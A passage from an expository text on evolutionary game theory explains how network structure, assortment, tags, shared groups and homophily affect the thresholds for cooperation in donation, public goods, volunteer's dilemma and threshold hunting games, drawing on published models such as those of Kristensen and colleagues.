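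The exact results limit this conclusion. On regular networks under death-birth updating, triangles lower the threshold, and the table above shows that the effect grows with group size. For groups of 101, the threshold is 57.8 on a ring and 99 on a random network. The lattice simulations used pairwise comparison, under which clustering has no effect on the weak-selection threshold, so they would not have shown this effect. They also tested the response to noise, and networks that respond to noise in the same way need not have the same threshold. The review also cites simulations in which clustering helped cooperation on scale-free networks.

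Strong selection also changes the threshold. On the square lattice with groups of five, Perc found that cooperators survived once r reached 3.74, whereas the weak-selection threshold for pairwise comparison is 5. Half the players cooperated at the start of Perc's runs, and it is easier for cooperators to survive from there than for a lone cooperator to take over.

Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, enlarged the groups on a square lattice from 5 to 445 members. The ratio r/n that cooperators needed fell as groups grew, although researchers had traditionally assumed that very large groups behave like a well-mixed population, where cooperators need r = n. The fall was steepest when players copied only their four nearest neighbours and shallowest when they copied anyone who shared a group with them. When players copy only their nearest neighbours,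 a cooperator collects payoffs from many players who are not its rivals.

Large groups need a lower multiplication factor r relative to their size n, but not a lower r in absolute terms. Defectors still won in groups of 301 at r/n = 0.24, or r ≈ 72, whereas in groups of five an r below 4 is enough for cooperation. Whether r/n or r matters depends on the good. The ratio r/n is what each member receives from one contributed unit, and r is the total value that unit creates.

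Defectors in large groups can also recover from near extinction. In one set of runs with groups of 445 and r/n = 0.6, cooperators first spread rapidly until few defectors remained. Those defectors belonged to hundreds of groups full of cooperators, earned more than anyone else, and eventually took over the whole lattice. With groups of five, cooperation declined from the start.

### When contributions do not add up

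In the volunteer's dilemma, one cooperator is enough to provide the good. Everyone in the group then receives b, however many cooperators there are, and each cooperator loses c. Peña and colleagues calculated when a cooperator takes over the population more easily than a defector under death-birth updating and weak selection. In their model, each player's payoff comes only from the group it hosts.

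| Neighbours k | b/c needed in a large well-mixed population | b/c needed on a large random regular network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (a ring) | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.46 |
| 8 | 9 | 8.82 |

The network helps cooperation, but very little when groups are large. In simulations with 100 players, the predictions held for random regular networks but failed for rings and lattices. With six or more neighbours, cooperation required a higher b/c on rings and lattices than in a well-mixed population, which cannot happen in linear games under the same update rule. This is probably because clustering puts volunteers in the same groups, where only one is needed, much as compact clusters waste cooperation in the snowdrift game.

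If the volunteers split the cost, the threshold on a large ring falls to 5/6, compared with 11/6 in a well-mixed population. Clustering now benefits volunteers because neighbouring volunteers reduce each other's share of the cost.

Some public goods yield nothing unless enough group members contribute. Perc and colleagues describe simulations of such goods on a square lattice, with groups of 25 and r/n = 0.6. When the minimum was two contributors, cooperators survived as a minority, because forming larger clusters brought them no further advantage. When it was 17, cooperators in sparse areas lost their contributions and died out, but dense clusters met the minimum and spread until they covered almost the whole lattice.

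## Homophily in pairwise games

On a fixed network, players interact with their neighbours and often compete with them too, so this competition can cancel the gain from helping them. Homophily can work without a network, and in most models of it players tend to meet others who resemble them but can copy anyone, so they compete no more with their partners than with strangers.

### The assortment rule

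Let p_C be the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and p_D the probability that a defector's partner does. In the donation game, cooperators earn bp_C − c on average and defectors earn bp_D. The assortment index s is p_C − p_D, so the difference is

b(p_C − p_D) − c = sb − c

Cooperators earn more than defectors when sb > c. With b/c = 3, s must be above 1/3. The rule depends only on the two strategies' average payoffs, so it holds whatever makes partners alike. If the whole population competes for the same places, the strategy that earns more also tends to spread.

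The rule has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, rb > c, where r is the relatedness of helper and recipient, and the two coincide when partners are relatives. Suppose each child copies the strategy of one parent, chosen at random, and parents pair up at random. Two siblings copy the same parent half the time, and otherwise their strategies are unrelated, so s = 1/2 and selection favors helping a sibling when b > 2c. For two cousins to inherit the same grandparent's strategy, each must copy the parent who links the two families, and those two parents must have copied the same grandparent. This happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, so selection favors helping a cousin when b > 8c.

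Ilan Eshel and Luigi Cavalli-Sforza brought non-random meetings into evolutionary game theory in 1982. They showed that enough assortment lets cooperation spread even when cooperators are rare, and that this assortment can come from family structure or from players choosing their companions. Bergstrom (2001), in *The Algebra of Assortativity and the Evolution of Cooperation*, also analysed populations in which cooperators are more likely than defectors to meet cooperators.

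*Evolutionarily stable networks* (Bayer, 2023) uses a matching rule from Bergstrom (2003). The rule is the same as in Grafen's 1979 model, with r in place of h, so s equals r at every mix of strategies. Bayer proved that evolution under this rule selects strategies that give the payoffs of others in the group r times the weight of the player's own.

Biologists disagree about how much such rules explain. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* argues that assortment is a consequence of whatever sustains cooperation, not itself a mechanism, and that theorists can end up adjusting relatedness in Hamilton's rule to fit each case. The second criticism doesn't apply to s when researchers measure it directly. The first does, because sb > c gives the amount of assortment that cooperation needs without identifying its cause.

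### The deficit in a finite population

Without homophily, s is zero only if the population is infinite. Among N players of whom i cooperate, a cooperator can meet i − 1 other cooperators and a defector can meet i, because nobody meets themselves. Hence

s = (i − 1)/(N − 1) − i/(N − 1) = −1/(N − 1)

Putting this into sb − c gives −(c + b/(N − 1)), the cooperator's disadvantage in a well-mixed population derived earlier. Homophily must offset this disadvantage before cooperators can do better than defectors.

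Now let players meet their own type with probability h and otherwise a random other member of the population. Then s = h − (1 − h)/(N − 1), and s reaches c/b when

h = [1 + (N − 1)c/b]/N

For b/c = 3 the target is s = 1/3 at every population size, but the homophily needed to reach it differs.

| Population size N | s without homophily | s needed | h needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.333 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
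| 10 | −0.111 | 0.333 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 0.333 | 0.334 |

A lone cooperator gets no help from homophily at any population size, because it has no other cooperator to meet. It can get past this stage only by chance, which is one reason to study these models with finite-population methods.

### Where sorting comes from

Kinship, a preference for similar partners, visible tags and shared groups can all sort players. Tags such as a colour or an accent do this if people treat those with the same tag better, and groups such as a workplace or club do it when their members mostly meet each other. Players who prefer certain partners can act on this by dropping links to defectors. Kun, Boza and Scheuring (2010) found in *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations* that this can raise a lone cooperator's chance of taking over.

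Kinship gives the same s whether cooperators are rare or common, but under preference s generally changes with their frequency. Bergstrom considered voluntary matching in which players can see each other's types, but imperfectly. Suppose 90% of cooperators and 30% of defectors look trustworthy. Everyone wants a trustworthy-looking partner, so the players who look trustworthy pair up, and the rest have to pair with each other.

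| Cooperators in the population | s |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.38 |
| 80% | 0.34 |
| 99% | 0.04 |

With b/c = 3, cooperation spreads only while s is above 1/3, which here happens when about 36% to 80% of the population cooperates. A large population that starts below 36% ends up all defectors, and one that starts above it settles at about 80% cooperators. When cooperators are rare, almost everyone who looks trustworthy is a defector, so choosing partners by looks helps too little to get cooperation started, though it can maintain cooperation once established.

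### Why the trait has to predict the strategy

People often sort by traits that have nothing obvious to do with cooperation. In a large population that is half red and half blue, everyone might meet only their own colour. If half of each colour cooperates, cooperators and defectors both meet cooperators half the time, so s = 0 despite complete segregation by colour.

Now let 80% of the reds and 20% of the blues cooperate. A cooperator is red with probability 0.8, so its partner cooperates with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For a defector the figure is 0.32, and s = 0.36. In general,

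s = h × V/[x(1 − x)]

where h is now the probability that a player's partner comes from its own colour group by preference and not by a random draw, x is the overall share of cooperators and V is the variance of that share across players' colours. The second factor measures how well the colour predicts the strategy. Here it is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, so even complete homophily by colour cannot raise s above 0.36.

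With b = 3 and c = 1, this is just enough for cooperators to earn more on average.

| | Red | Blue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1.04 |
| Defectors | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

Cooperators do better overall only because most of them are red, and this advantage is temporary. Within each colour, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator, so under the replicator equation the ratio of cooperators to defectors among the reds falls as fast as it would in a well-mixed population. As defectors spread among the reds, red stops being a sign of cooperation and cooperators lose their advantage.

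Homophily by strategy sorts players by the behaviour itself, but homophily by a trait needs a process that keeps re-creating the link between trait and strategy. A steady supply of new traits might do this. If the first player with a new colour is a cooperator, and others copy both its colour and its strategy, everyone with that colour cooperates until a defector appears among them.

### Models with tags

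Biologists call an extreme version of this idea the green-beard effect. A single gene gives its carriers a visible tag, such as a green beard, and makes them help others who have it. In later models, the tag and the willingness to help are separate characteristics.

Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod published the best-known of these models in 2001. Each player has a tolerance and a tag, a number between 0 and 1. It helps a randomly chosen partner if their tags differ by no more than its tolerance. Players copy the tag and tolerance of those who earn more, with occasional mutations. Players could not reciprocate, yet in the simulations they helped in most encounters. Groups with similar tags and low tolerance took over and gradually became more tolerant. Less tolerant players whose tags were close enough to receive help, but who gave little, then displaced them and founded the next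 group.

Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected in 2002 that the model contained no real defectors. Tolerance could not fall below zero, so even the least generous player had to help anyone whose tag exactly matched its own, and exact matches were common because offspring usually inherited their parent's tag unchanged. When players could also refuse to help exact matches, cooperation failed to evolve. As in the red and blue example, a player that refuses saves the cost of helping but keeps its tag, so it still receives help from others.

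In 2006 Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen studied what happens when defectors can carry the same tag, or "beard", as altruists. If one gene always determined both the tag and altruism, the dynamics were so unstable that altruism disappeared. If separate, loosely linked genes determined them, many beard colours coexisted and altruism persisted. Defectors spread among the bearers of whichever colour had become common, altruists with rarer colours then did better, and so the favoured colour kept changing. Altruism still needed some spatial structure, as in most tag models of that period, but weak structure was enough.

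### Similarity in a trait that drifts

Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation by phenotypic similarity*, found conditions under which tags favor cooperation without spatial structure. Each player has a whole-number trait and is either a cooperator, who helps everyone with the same trait, or a defector, who helps nobody. In each generation, each of N new players chooses a parent from the whole population with probability proportional to the parent's fitness. The new player inherits the parent's strategy, except that with probability u it adopts a random one. It also inherits the parent's trait, which increases by one with probability v and decreases by one with probability v.

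Because the population is finite, any two players have a common ancestor, typically about N generations back. Their traits have had limited time to drift apart, so the population stays in a cluster that wanders along the number line. Two players with the same trait tend to have a more recent common ancestor than two random players, so they are more likely to have the same strategy.

Under weak selection, the condition for cooperators to be more common than defectors in the long run depends on two probabilities, both calculated as if payoffs had no effect. Choose a random pair with the same trait, and then a third player at random. G is the probability that the two members of the pair have the same strategy, and G′ is the probability that the first member and the third player do. In a large population the critical ratio is

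(b/c)* = 1/R, where R = (G − G′)/(1 − G′)

This is Hamilton's rule with R as relatedness, and R plays the same role as s above. But Antal and colleagues point out that G′ gives more weight to players who share their trait with many others, so it is not the usual average over the population.

If strategies rarely mutate and traits mutate often (Nu is small and Nv is large), two players with the same trait have different strategies with probability 0.5Nu, and the first player and the third do with probability 0.933Nu. This makes R = 1 − 0.5/0.933 = 0.464, and the critical ratio is

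(b/c)* = 1 + 2/√3 ≈ 2.15

For other games, this best case corresponds to a structure coefficient σ of 1 + √3, or about 2.73. That is enough to favour cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma used earlier for tit-for-tat, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, because σ(3 − 1) is about 5.46, which exceeds 5 − 0.

The critical ratio falls as traits mutate more often. A trait that hardly ever changes does not help cooperation, as in the model with blood types and hair colours. With Nu close to zero, the ratio is 9.6 when 2Nv = 0.1, 2.9 when 2Nv = 1 and 2.2 when 2Nv = 10. Strategy mutations raise the ratio, because each one can put a defector among cooperators with the same trait. When traits mutate often, the ratio rises from 2.15 at very small Nu to 2.57 at 2Nu = 1, and then grows roughly as the square root of 2Nu.

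Since N multiplies both rates, there is a best population size. The table shows results from the formulas of Antal and colleagues for v = 0.01 and u = 0.0001, corrected to exclude self-play.

| Population size N | (b/c)* |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 5.7 |

At N = 100, only about two players per generation change their trait. At N = 100,000, ten players per generation pick a strategy at random, and common ancestors lie so far back that a shared trait is weak evidence of a shared strategy. Finite population size helps cooperation in this model but hinders it in a well-mixed donation game.

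Players also have to copy their trait and strategy from the same parent. If they copied them from different people, G and G′ would be equal, R would be zero and no benefit would be large enough to favor cooperation.

### More traits and imperfect recognition

When players compare a single trait on a number line, two unrelated lineages can easily drift back to the same value. This happens less often when players compare several traits, so a match is better evidence of common descent. Antal and colleagues found that, in the limit of infinitely many traits, the critical ratio approaches 1 when traits mutate often and strategies rarely do. In *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition*, Kroumi (2026) proved that each additional trait lowers the ratio and that, with two or more traits, it approaches 1 as trait mutation becomes very frequent.

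Kroumi also modelled imperfect recognition. Cooperators help a partner at distance d with probability e^(−αd), where α measures how sharply they discriminate. If α = 0.5, they always help an exact match, help a partner one step away 61% of the time and help a partner two steps away 37% of the time. The table is for a large population with rare strategy mutations and an average of three trait mutations per generation.

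| Traits compared | Recognition | (b/c)* |
|---|---|---|
| One | Exact | 2.40 |
| Very many | Exact | 1.19 |
| Very many | α = 0.5 | 1.52 |

Sharper discrimination always lowered the threshold. More generous cooperators have more partners, but they give the extra help to players who are less likely to cooperate. Cooperation survives some recognition errors, which matters because real organisms rarely recognise each other perfectly.

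### Shared groups

*Evolutionary dynamics in set structured populations* (Tarnita, Antal and colleagues, 2009) applies the same method to groups. There are M sets, which could be clubs, workplaces or places to forage, and each player belongs to K of them. Two players play once for every set they have in common. A player who copies somebody adopts both their strategy and their sets, except that with probability v the player chooses K sets at random instead of copying theirs. Sets whose members do well therefore attract more members.

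For a large population with rare strategy mutations, the critical ratio is

(b/c)* = [K(ν + 2) + M(ν² + 3ν + 3)/(ν(ν + 2))]/(M − K)

where ν = 2Nv. The table gives its value when each player belongs to one set.

| Players choosing sets at random per generation (Nv) | 10 sets | 100 sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17.7 | 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 2.1 |

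If people hardly ever move, everyone ends up in the same set, and if they move all the time, sets contain a random mix of strategies. Both extremes are equivalent to a well-mixed population. The model with traits on an infinite number line has no such upper limit on movement, because a mutant can keep moving to unoccupied positions, whereas with ten sets it soon joins unrelated individuals.

Tarnita and colleagues give the lowest possible ratio as roughly 1 + 2√(K/M). This approximation assumes many more sets (M) than memberships (K). For K = 1, it gives 1.20 with 100 sets, close to the exact 1.24, but with ten sets it gives 1.63, well below the exact 2.10.

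Cooperation again evolves most easily at an intermediate population size. With v = 0.01, ten sets and one membership per player, the critical ratio is about 7 for 20 players, 2.1 for 200 and 8 for 3,000. In small populations the deficit of −1/(N − 1) raises the ratio, and with only two players selection never favors cooperation. In large populations, too many players choose sets at random in each generation for any set to stay cooperative.

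Belonging to more sets hinders the evolution of cooperation if cooperators help everyone they share a set with, but favors it in an extension of the model where they help only those with whom they share at least L sets, with L greater than 1. Tarnita and colleagues calculated the lowest critical ratios for 100 players and ten sets.

| Sets per player | Shared sets needed for help | Lowest (b/c)* |
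|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 7.94 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.58 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.16 |

There are 252 ways to choose five sets out of ten, so two players choosing at random would match completely once in 252 times, compared with once in ten if each chose a single set. A complete match is therefore strong evidence that both inherited their memberships, and probably their strategy, from the same source.

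Chen and colleagues derived the same formula for a trait with r possible values as for a single set membership, with r in place of M. At the best mutation rate for the trait, the critical ratio is 7.2 for a trait with two values, 3.5 for four, 2.1 for ten and 1.2 for a hundred. Two camps are thus a poor basis for cooperation, even if everybody interacts only within their own camp.

Chen and colleagues also considered players who interact based on two traits. Under weak selection, each trait has its own condition, although payoffs from both add to a player's fitness. If one trait restricts the values of the other, only the values that remain possible count. For example, if the second trait must stay within one step of the first, it has three possible values and a threshold of at least 4.4, however many values exist. In simulations with stronger selection, payoffs from one trait did affect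 cooperation on the other.

All these thresholds assume weak selection and copying from the whole population. Tarnita and colleagues tested theirs in simulations of 500 million generations each. As they weakened selection, the ratio at which the share of cooperators passed one-half approached the predicted value. The copying assumption is harder to justify for people, who learn mostly from those they meet. With such learning, local competition could again cancel some of the benefit.

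### How homophily itself evolves

These models assume that players tend to interact with similar partners. Feng Fu, Martin Nowak and colleagues asked in *The Evolution of Homophily* (2012) when natural selection would produce this tendency. Players in their model have a visible trait and a heritable preference for partners who are like or unlike themselves, and payoffs depend on whether two partners match. Homophily evolved under a wide range of conditions.

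Bayer notes that models of this type assume an advantage to associating with one's own group. They explain why homophily spreads when interacting with similar partners gives higher payoffs, but they don't explain the advantage itself. In the donation game, similar partners give higher payoffs only when similarity predicts cooperation, a condition that the models with drifting traits and sets can meet.

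Bayer describes how homophily can persist with almost no preference for it. Some members of a group dislike any link between their group and another, including links that other members form. Evolution under assortative matching has made players give some weight to the payoffs of those around them, so a player without this dislike still avoids outside links to spare the members who have it.

Suppose that an outside link gives the player who forms it a payoff of 1 and lowers the payoff of each member who dislikes it by 0.5, and that players count the losses of others at one-fifth of their own. Ten such members are then enough to cancel the gain, whether they make up 10% of a group of 100 or 0.1% of a group of 10,000. Bayer proved that as groups grow and the share of biased members shrinks towards zero, homophily rises to its maximum, whereas among purely self-interested players it would vanish.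 The result depends on players weighing the feelings of everyone in a large group, which is a strong assumption about people who may not know each other.

### When some mixing helps

Complete segregation gives cooperators the highest possible s, but if players copy only those they are linked to, it also prevents defectors from ever copying cooperators. Chiang and Takahashi (2011) simulated this trade-off in *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity*, for help in which people who have received a favour do one for somebody else.

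Players differ in whether they start helping without having received help and in whether they pass on help they have received.

| | Passes help on | Does not pass help on |
|---|---|---|
| Starts helping | Perfect cooperator | Classical cooperator |
| Does not start helping | Reciprocal cooperator | Defector |

Each type began on its own square lattice with no links to the other types, so homophily by strategy was complete. Chiang and Takahashi then redirected a proportion of the links towards other types. Players occasionally copied the highest earner among their neighbours and themselves.

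In contests between perfect cooperators and defectors, each starting with half the population, defectors won on most networks. Perfect cooperators ended up with more than half only when they kept most of their links among themselves. Within that range, a few links to defectors increased their share, because defectors at the boundary could see and copy successful cooperators, but beyond a certain point more such links no longer helped. Classical cooperators always lost to defectors, because they do not return help to one another and so even a tight cluster of them earns too little.

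With all four types present, the researchers used a search algorithm to find the links that most favoured each type. Perfect cooperators averaged 70% of the population on the ten networks best for them, while defectors averaged 99% on the networks best for defectors. In the ten networks best for perfect cooperators, defectors redirected none of their links to perfect cooperators and about half to reciprocal cooperators, who never help first and so give a defector nothing unless somebody else has helped them. The algorithm chose these patterns to maximise one type's share, so they show what a favourable mixture looks like, but not that players would form it themselves.

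## Public goods games in groups formed by homophily

Many cooperative tasks, such as hunting a large animal, involve more than two people. When the benefits of contributing simply add up, the assortment rule for pairs extends to groups, adjusted for the part of its own contribution that each contributor gets back.

### The linear game

In a group of n, a cooperator has on average (n − 1)p_C cooperating companions and a defector has (n − 1)p_D. Each contribution returns rc/n to every member, so the average payoffs are

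cooperator: (rc/n)[1 + (n − 1)p_C] − c

defector: (rc/n)(n − 1)p_D

The assortment index s is p_C − p_D, so cooperators earn more when

(r/n)[1 + (n − 1)s] > 1

With n = 5 and r = 3, this requires s to be above 1/6, because a contributor gives its companions 2.4 in total and ends up 0.4 worse off, so 2.4s must exceed 0.4. Van Veelen (2009) proved in *Group selection, kin selection, altruism and cooperation* that this form of Hamilton's rule gives the direction of selection in every linear public goods game, whatever makes the members of a group alike.

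Larger groups need more assortment for the same r, because each contributor gets back a smaller share. The table is for r = 3.

| Group size n | s needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.32 |
| Very large | 0.33 |

In general, the requirement approaches 1/r. At the other extreme, if every group contains the same number of cooperators, s is −1/(n − 1). The square bracket is then zero, so contributing never gives a net benefit, however large r is.

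A finite population also raises the r that contributors need to earn more than defectors. If groups of five form at random in a population of 20, s is −1/19 and r must exceed about 6.3 instead of 5.

### Why average similarity is not enough

The benefit one cooperator adds often depends on how many others cooperate. Suppose a hunt succeeds only if at least two members of a group of three join it. All three share the meat, but only the hunters bear the cost.

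| | Hunt succeeds | Hunt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | W = 2 | X = −1 |
| Defector | Y = 3 | Z = 0 |

A rare cooperator needs a relative in its group, since relatives share its strategy and strangers almost certainly defect. The next table compares two populations with the same s. In one, 30% of groups consist of three relatives, and in the other, 90% consist of two relatives and a stranger. All remaining groups contain only strangers.

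| | Some groups of three relatives | Many groups with two relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Assortment index s | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that a rare cooperator has a relative in its group | 30% | 60% |
| Rare cooperator's average payoff | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Defectors earn 0, so cooperation dies out in the first population and spreads in the second. In a linear game with r = 2, cooperation spreads when s is above 1/4, so it would spread in both. If the hunt needed all three members, cooperators would do better in the first population than in the second, because two relatives and a defecting stranger would always fail.

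Van Veelen showed that relatedness still gives correct predictions in nonlinear two-player games if the formula is adjusted, but that it can be the wrong quantity in larger groups. A correct prediction then requires the probability of each way a group can divide into families.

### Three ways to form a group

Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm (2022), in *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies*, calculated these probabilities for the threshold game. They model an infinite population in which each player always cooperates or always defects. A player's payoff determines how many offspring it has, and the offspring inherit its strategy. Each group starts with one random member and adds one recruit at a time under one of three rules.

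| Rule | Who joins next |
|---|---|
| Leader driven | A relative of the leader with probability h, otherwise a stranger |
| Members recruit | A random current member brings a relative with probability h, otherwise a stranger |
| Members attract | Each current member attracts a relative with weight 1, and the group attracts strangers with total weight α |

The homophily level h is the expected share of recruits who are related to someone already in the group. Under the members-attract rule, the jth recruit is a relative with probability j/(α + j), and h is the average of these probabilities.

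The leader-driven rule is inspired by foraging bands of the Nambikwara people in Brazil, which form around a leader. Nambikwara leaders gain their position by reputation, whereas leaders in the model are chosen at random.

### A group of three

The three-member hunt can be solved by hand. Let x be the share of cooperators in the population. With no homophily, cooperating instead of defecting raises a player's payoff by 2 if exactly one companion cooperates, because the player then makes the hunt succeed. Otherwise it lowers the payoff by 1, because the hunt either fails anyway or would have succeeded without the player.

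Cooperators therefore do better than defectors when the chance of having exactly one cooperating companion, 2x(1 − x), exceeds 1/3. This holds when x is between 21% and 79%. Cooperators die out if they start below 21% and settle at 79% if they start above it.

With leader-driven groups, there are three cases to average.

| Group | Probability | Cooperator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff |
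|---|---|---|---|
| Three relatives | h² | 2 | 0 |
| Two relatives and a stranger | 2h(1 − h) | 1 + x | x |
| Three strangers | (1 − h)² | 2 − 3(1 − x)² | 3x² |

Cooperators lead by 2 in groups of three relatives and by 1 in groups with two. Their overall advantage is

2h + (1 − h)²[6x(1 − x) − 1]

When cooperators are rare, this is 2h − (1 − h)², which is positive if h exceeds 2 − √3, or about 0.27. Two members of such a group are relatives with probability h(2 + h)/3, so this threshold corresponds to s = 0.20.

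| Homophily h | Cooperators spread if they start above | Population settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 98% |
| Above 0.27 | 0% | 100% |

Homophily thus lowers the barrier that cooperators have to cross and raises the share they reach afterwards.

### The order in which outcomes change

In general, three things change as homophily rises from zero, each at its own critical level.

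- Cooperators become able to persist alongside defectors, if enough of them are present at the start.
- Rare cooperators become able to invade a population of defectors.
- Rare defectors lose the ability to invade a population of cooperators.

The first change comes before the other two unless cooperators can already persist at h = 0, as in the group of three. The order of the other two depends on the payoffs. In the group of three, they happen at the same level of homophily because the payoffs are symmetric.

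Kristensen and colleagues worked through a hunt by eight people with the same payoffs and a threshold of five. Cooperators could not persist without homophily. As h rose, defectors lost the ability to invade before rare cooperators gained it. At values of h between these two changes, all-cooperation and all-defection were both stable, so the outcome depended on where the population started. With a threshold of four and a loss of only 0.5 from a failed hunt, cooperators could persist without homophily, and rare cooperators gained the ability to invade before defectors lost it. At values of h between these changes, each strategy could invade the other, so they coexisted from any starting mix.

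The main results held with a smooth S-shaped curve in place of the sharp threshold, so that each extra hunter raised the returns a little. When the curve was too shallow, the game was nearly linear and cooperators again needed homophily to persist.

### Why cooperation can outlast homophily

Homophily gets cooperation started by putting the first few cooperators together. Once cooperators are common, random groups contain enough of them for the hunt to succeed, and one player's choice often decides whether it does. In groups of three, a population that reached full cooperation at h = 0.3 would therefore still have 79% cooperators after homophily had disappeared, while a population that never had any homophily would have none.

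Cooperation disappears when homophily is lost if cooperators gain less from a successful hunt. If a successful hunt is worth 1 to a cooperator instead of 2, with the other payoffs unchanged, cooperators in leader-driven groups of three can persist only if h is above 0.22, and rare cooperators can invade only if h is above 0.42. The table shows what happens to a population as homophily slowly falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and then rises again, while mutation keeps a few cooperators present.

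| Homophily h | Cooperators while h falls | Cooperators while h rises again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 68% | Almost none |
| 0.3 | 55% | Almost none |
| 0.25 | 47% | Almost none |
| 0.2 | Almost none | Almost none |

A fall in homophily (h) from 0.25 to 0.2 destroys cooperation, and raising h back to 0.25, or even to 0.4, does not restore it. Cooperation can recover if enough cooperators arrive together. At h = 0.3, they would need to make up more than 19% of the population.

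Kristensen and colleagues propose this as a history of human cooperation. They suggest that early humans mostly interacted with relatives, so kin selection could establish cooperation, which then persisted as people began to deal with strangers. Archaeological evidence supports the idea that contacts widened. Before about 1.6 million years ago, hominins moved materials about 13 kilometres, roughly the width of a chimpanzee's home range, and after 130,000 years ago, hundreds of kilometres.

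The evidence about payoffs is less direct. Returns from hunting tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Laboratory public goods games are linear, but many participants contribute more when others do, as if they were playing a threshold game. The researchers interpret this as a habit formed in real nonlinear situations, but people used to repeated dealings and reputations might behave the same way.

### Which rule helps cooperation most

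The leader-driven rule favours cooperation most, because it produces the largest families within groups. Strangers in a leader-driven group never bring relatives, so all the other recruits belong to the leader's family. Under the other two rules, each stranger can start a new family, which may consist of defectors.

The difference grows with group size. The table gives the expected share of the group that belongs to the first member's family when h = 0.8.

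| Group size | Leader driven | Members recruit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 67% |
| 100 | 80% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 27% |

When members recruit, even the largest family's share of the group shrinks towards zero as the group becomes very large. When members attract, strangers become less likely to join as the group grows, because the relatives' total weight keeps rising while α stays fixed. The largest families therefore keep a stable share of the group. For this reason, Kristensen and colleagues rank the members-recruit rule as the least favourable.

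In small groups the rules differ less, and their ranking can change. The next table shows how much homophily rare cooperators need to invade, with the original hunt payoffs.

| Group size and threshold | Leader driven | Members recruit | Members attract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members, 2 hunters needed | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.267 |
| 4 members, 3 hunters needed | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The leader-driven and members-recruit rules give identical results for groups of three, because it makes no difference whose relative the second of the two recruits is. The calculations become much heavier with group size, and the published comparison of critical homophily levels only covers groups of up to 18.

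### Group size and the threshold

Without homophily, it is harder for cooperation to persist in larger groups, because a single player is less likely to decide whether the hunt succeeds. With the original payoffs, a player's chance of doing so must exceed 1/3 for cooperation to persist, whatever the group size. The table gives the highest value of this chance that any mix of strategies can produce when success requires half the group to hunt.

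| Group size | Highest chance of making the difference | Can cooperation persist without homophily? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | Yes |
| 6 | 35% | Yes |
| 8 | 29% | No |
| 10 | 26% | No |

Very low and very high thresholds are more favourable than intermediate ones. In a group of eight, the highest chance is 40% when the hunt needs two or seven people, but 29% when it needs four or five. De Jaegher (2020) found the same pattern in a well-mixed population in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*. When contributing is costly enough, low and high thresholds sustain more cooperation than intermediate ones, at which cooperation may not evolve at all.

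A high threshold protects established cooperation because one defector can ruin the hunt for everyone, but it also means that rare cooperators need many relatives in the same group. Kristensen and colleagues found that cooperators can then invade only if homophily is strong.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that offspring from all groups compete across the whole population. If relatives meet because they stay near their birthplace, local competition can cancel the gain from helping, as in Taylor's model of altruism. The results therefore apply best when people recognise relatives or seek them out, and when success in one group does not come at the expense of others nearby.

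The model also treats homophily as a fixed parameter, h, so cooperation cannot affect it. Kristensen and colleagues speculate that the gains from cooperating with strangers may have encouraged people to seek out more strangers, which would have lowered homophily further. *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple*, a simulation study, describes another effect that a fixed h cannot capture. When prosocial people mostly meet each other, it helps them cooperate in groups but gives everyone else fewer chances to learn cooperation from them.

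An infinite population also leaves out chance. In a population of 20, the 21% barrier in the group of three is only about four players, which cooperators could reach by luck. For a large but finite population under weak selection, the payoff difference from the group of three can be put into the fixation formula of the Moran process. At h = 0 the advantages and disadvantages cancel, and a lone cooperator takes over with a probability of about 1/N. If recruits match the leader's strategy with probability h, any h above zero raises this probability above 1/N, although rare cooperators in an infinite population need h above 0.27 to spread.

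Stronger selection would make a takeover much harder at low h, because the population would tend to stay near the mix at which the two strategies coexist. Chance can also eliminate cooperators from such a mix. Homophily reduces this risk by raising the share of cooperators in the mix.

### The Volunteer's Dilemma

The Volunteer's Dilemma has a threshold of one contributor, while Kristensen and colleagues consider only higher thresholds. A lone volunteer earns b − c among defectors who earn nothing, so volunteers can invade without homophily. Reaching a state where everyone volunteers is much harder.

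Among volunteers, a rare defector enjoys b for free unless its whole group consists of defectors. Under the leader-driven rule, this happens only if every recruit is a relative, with probability h^(n−1). Defectors therefore stay out when

h^(n−1) > c/b

For pairs, this is the assortment rule, h > c/b. The required h rises steeply for larger groups. The table uses b/c = 3 and an infinite population.

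| Group size | Volunteers without homophily | h needed for everyone to volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.89 |

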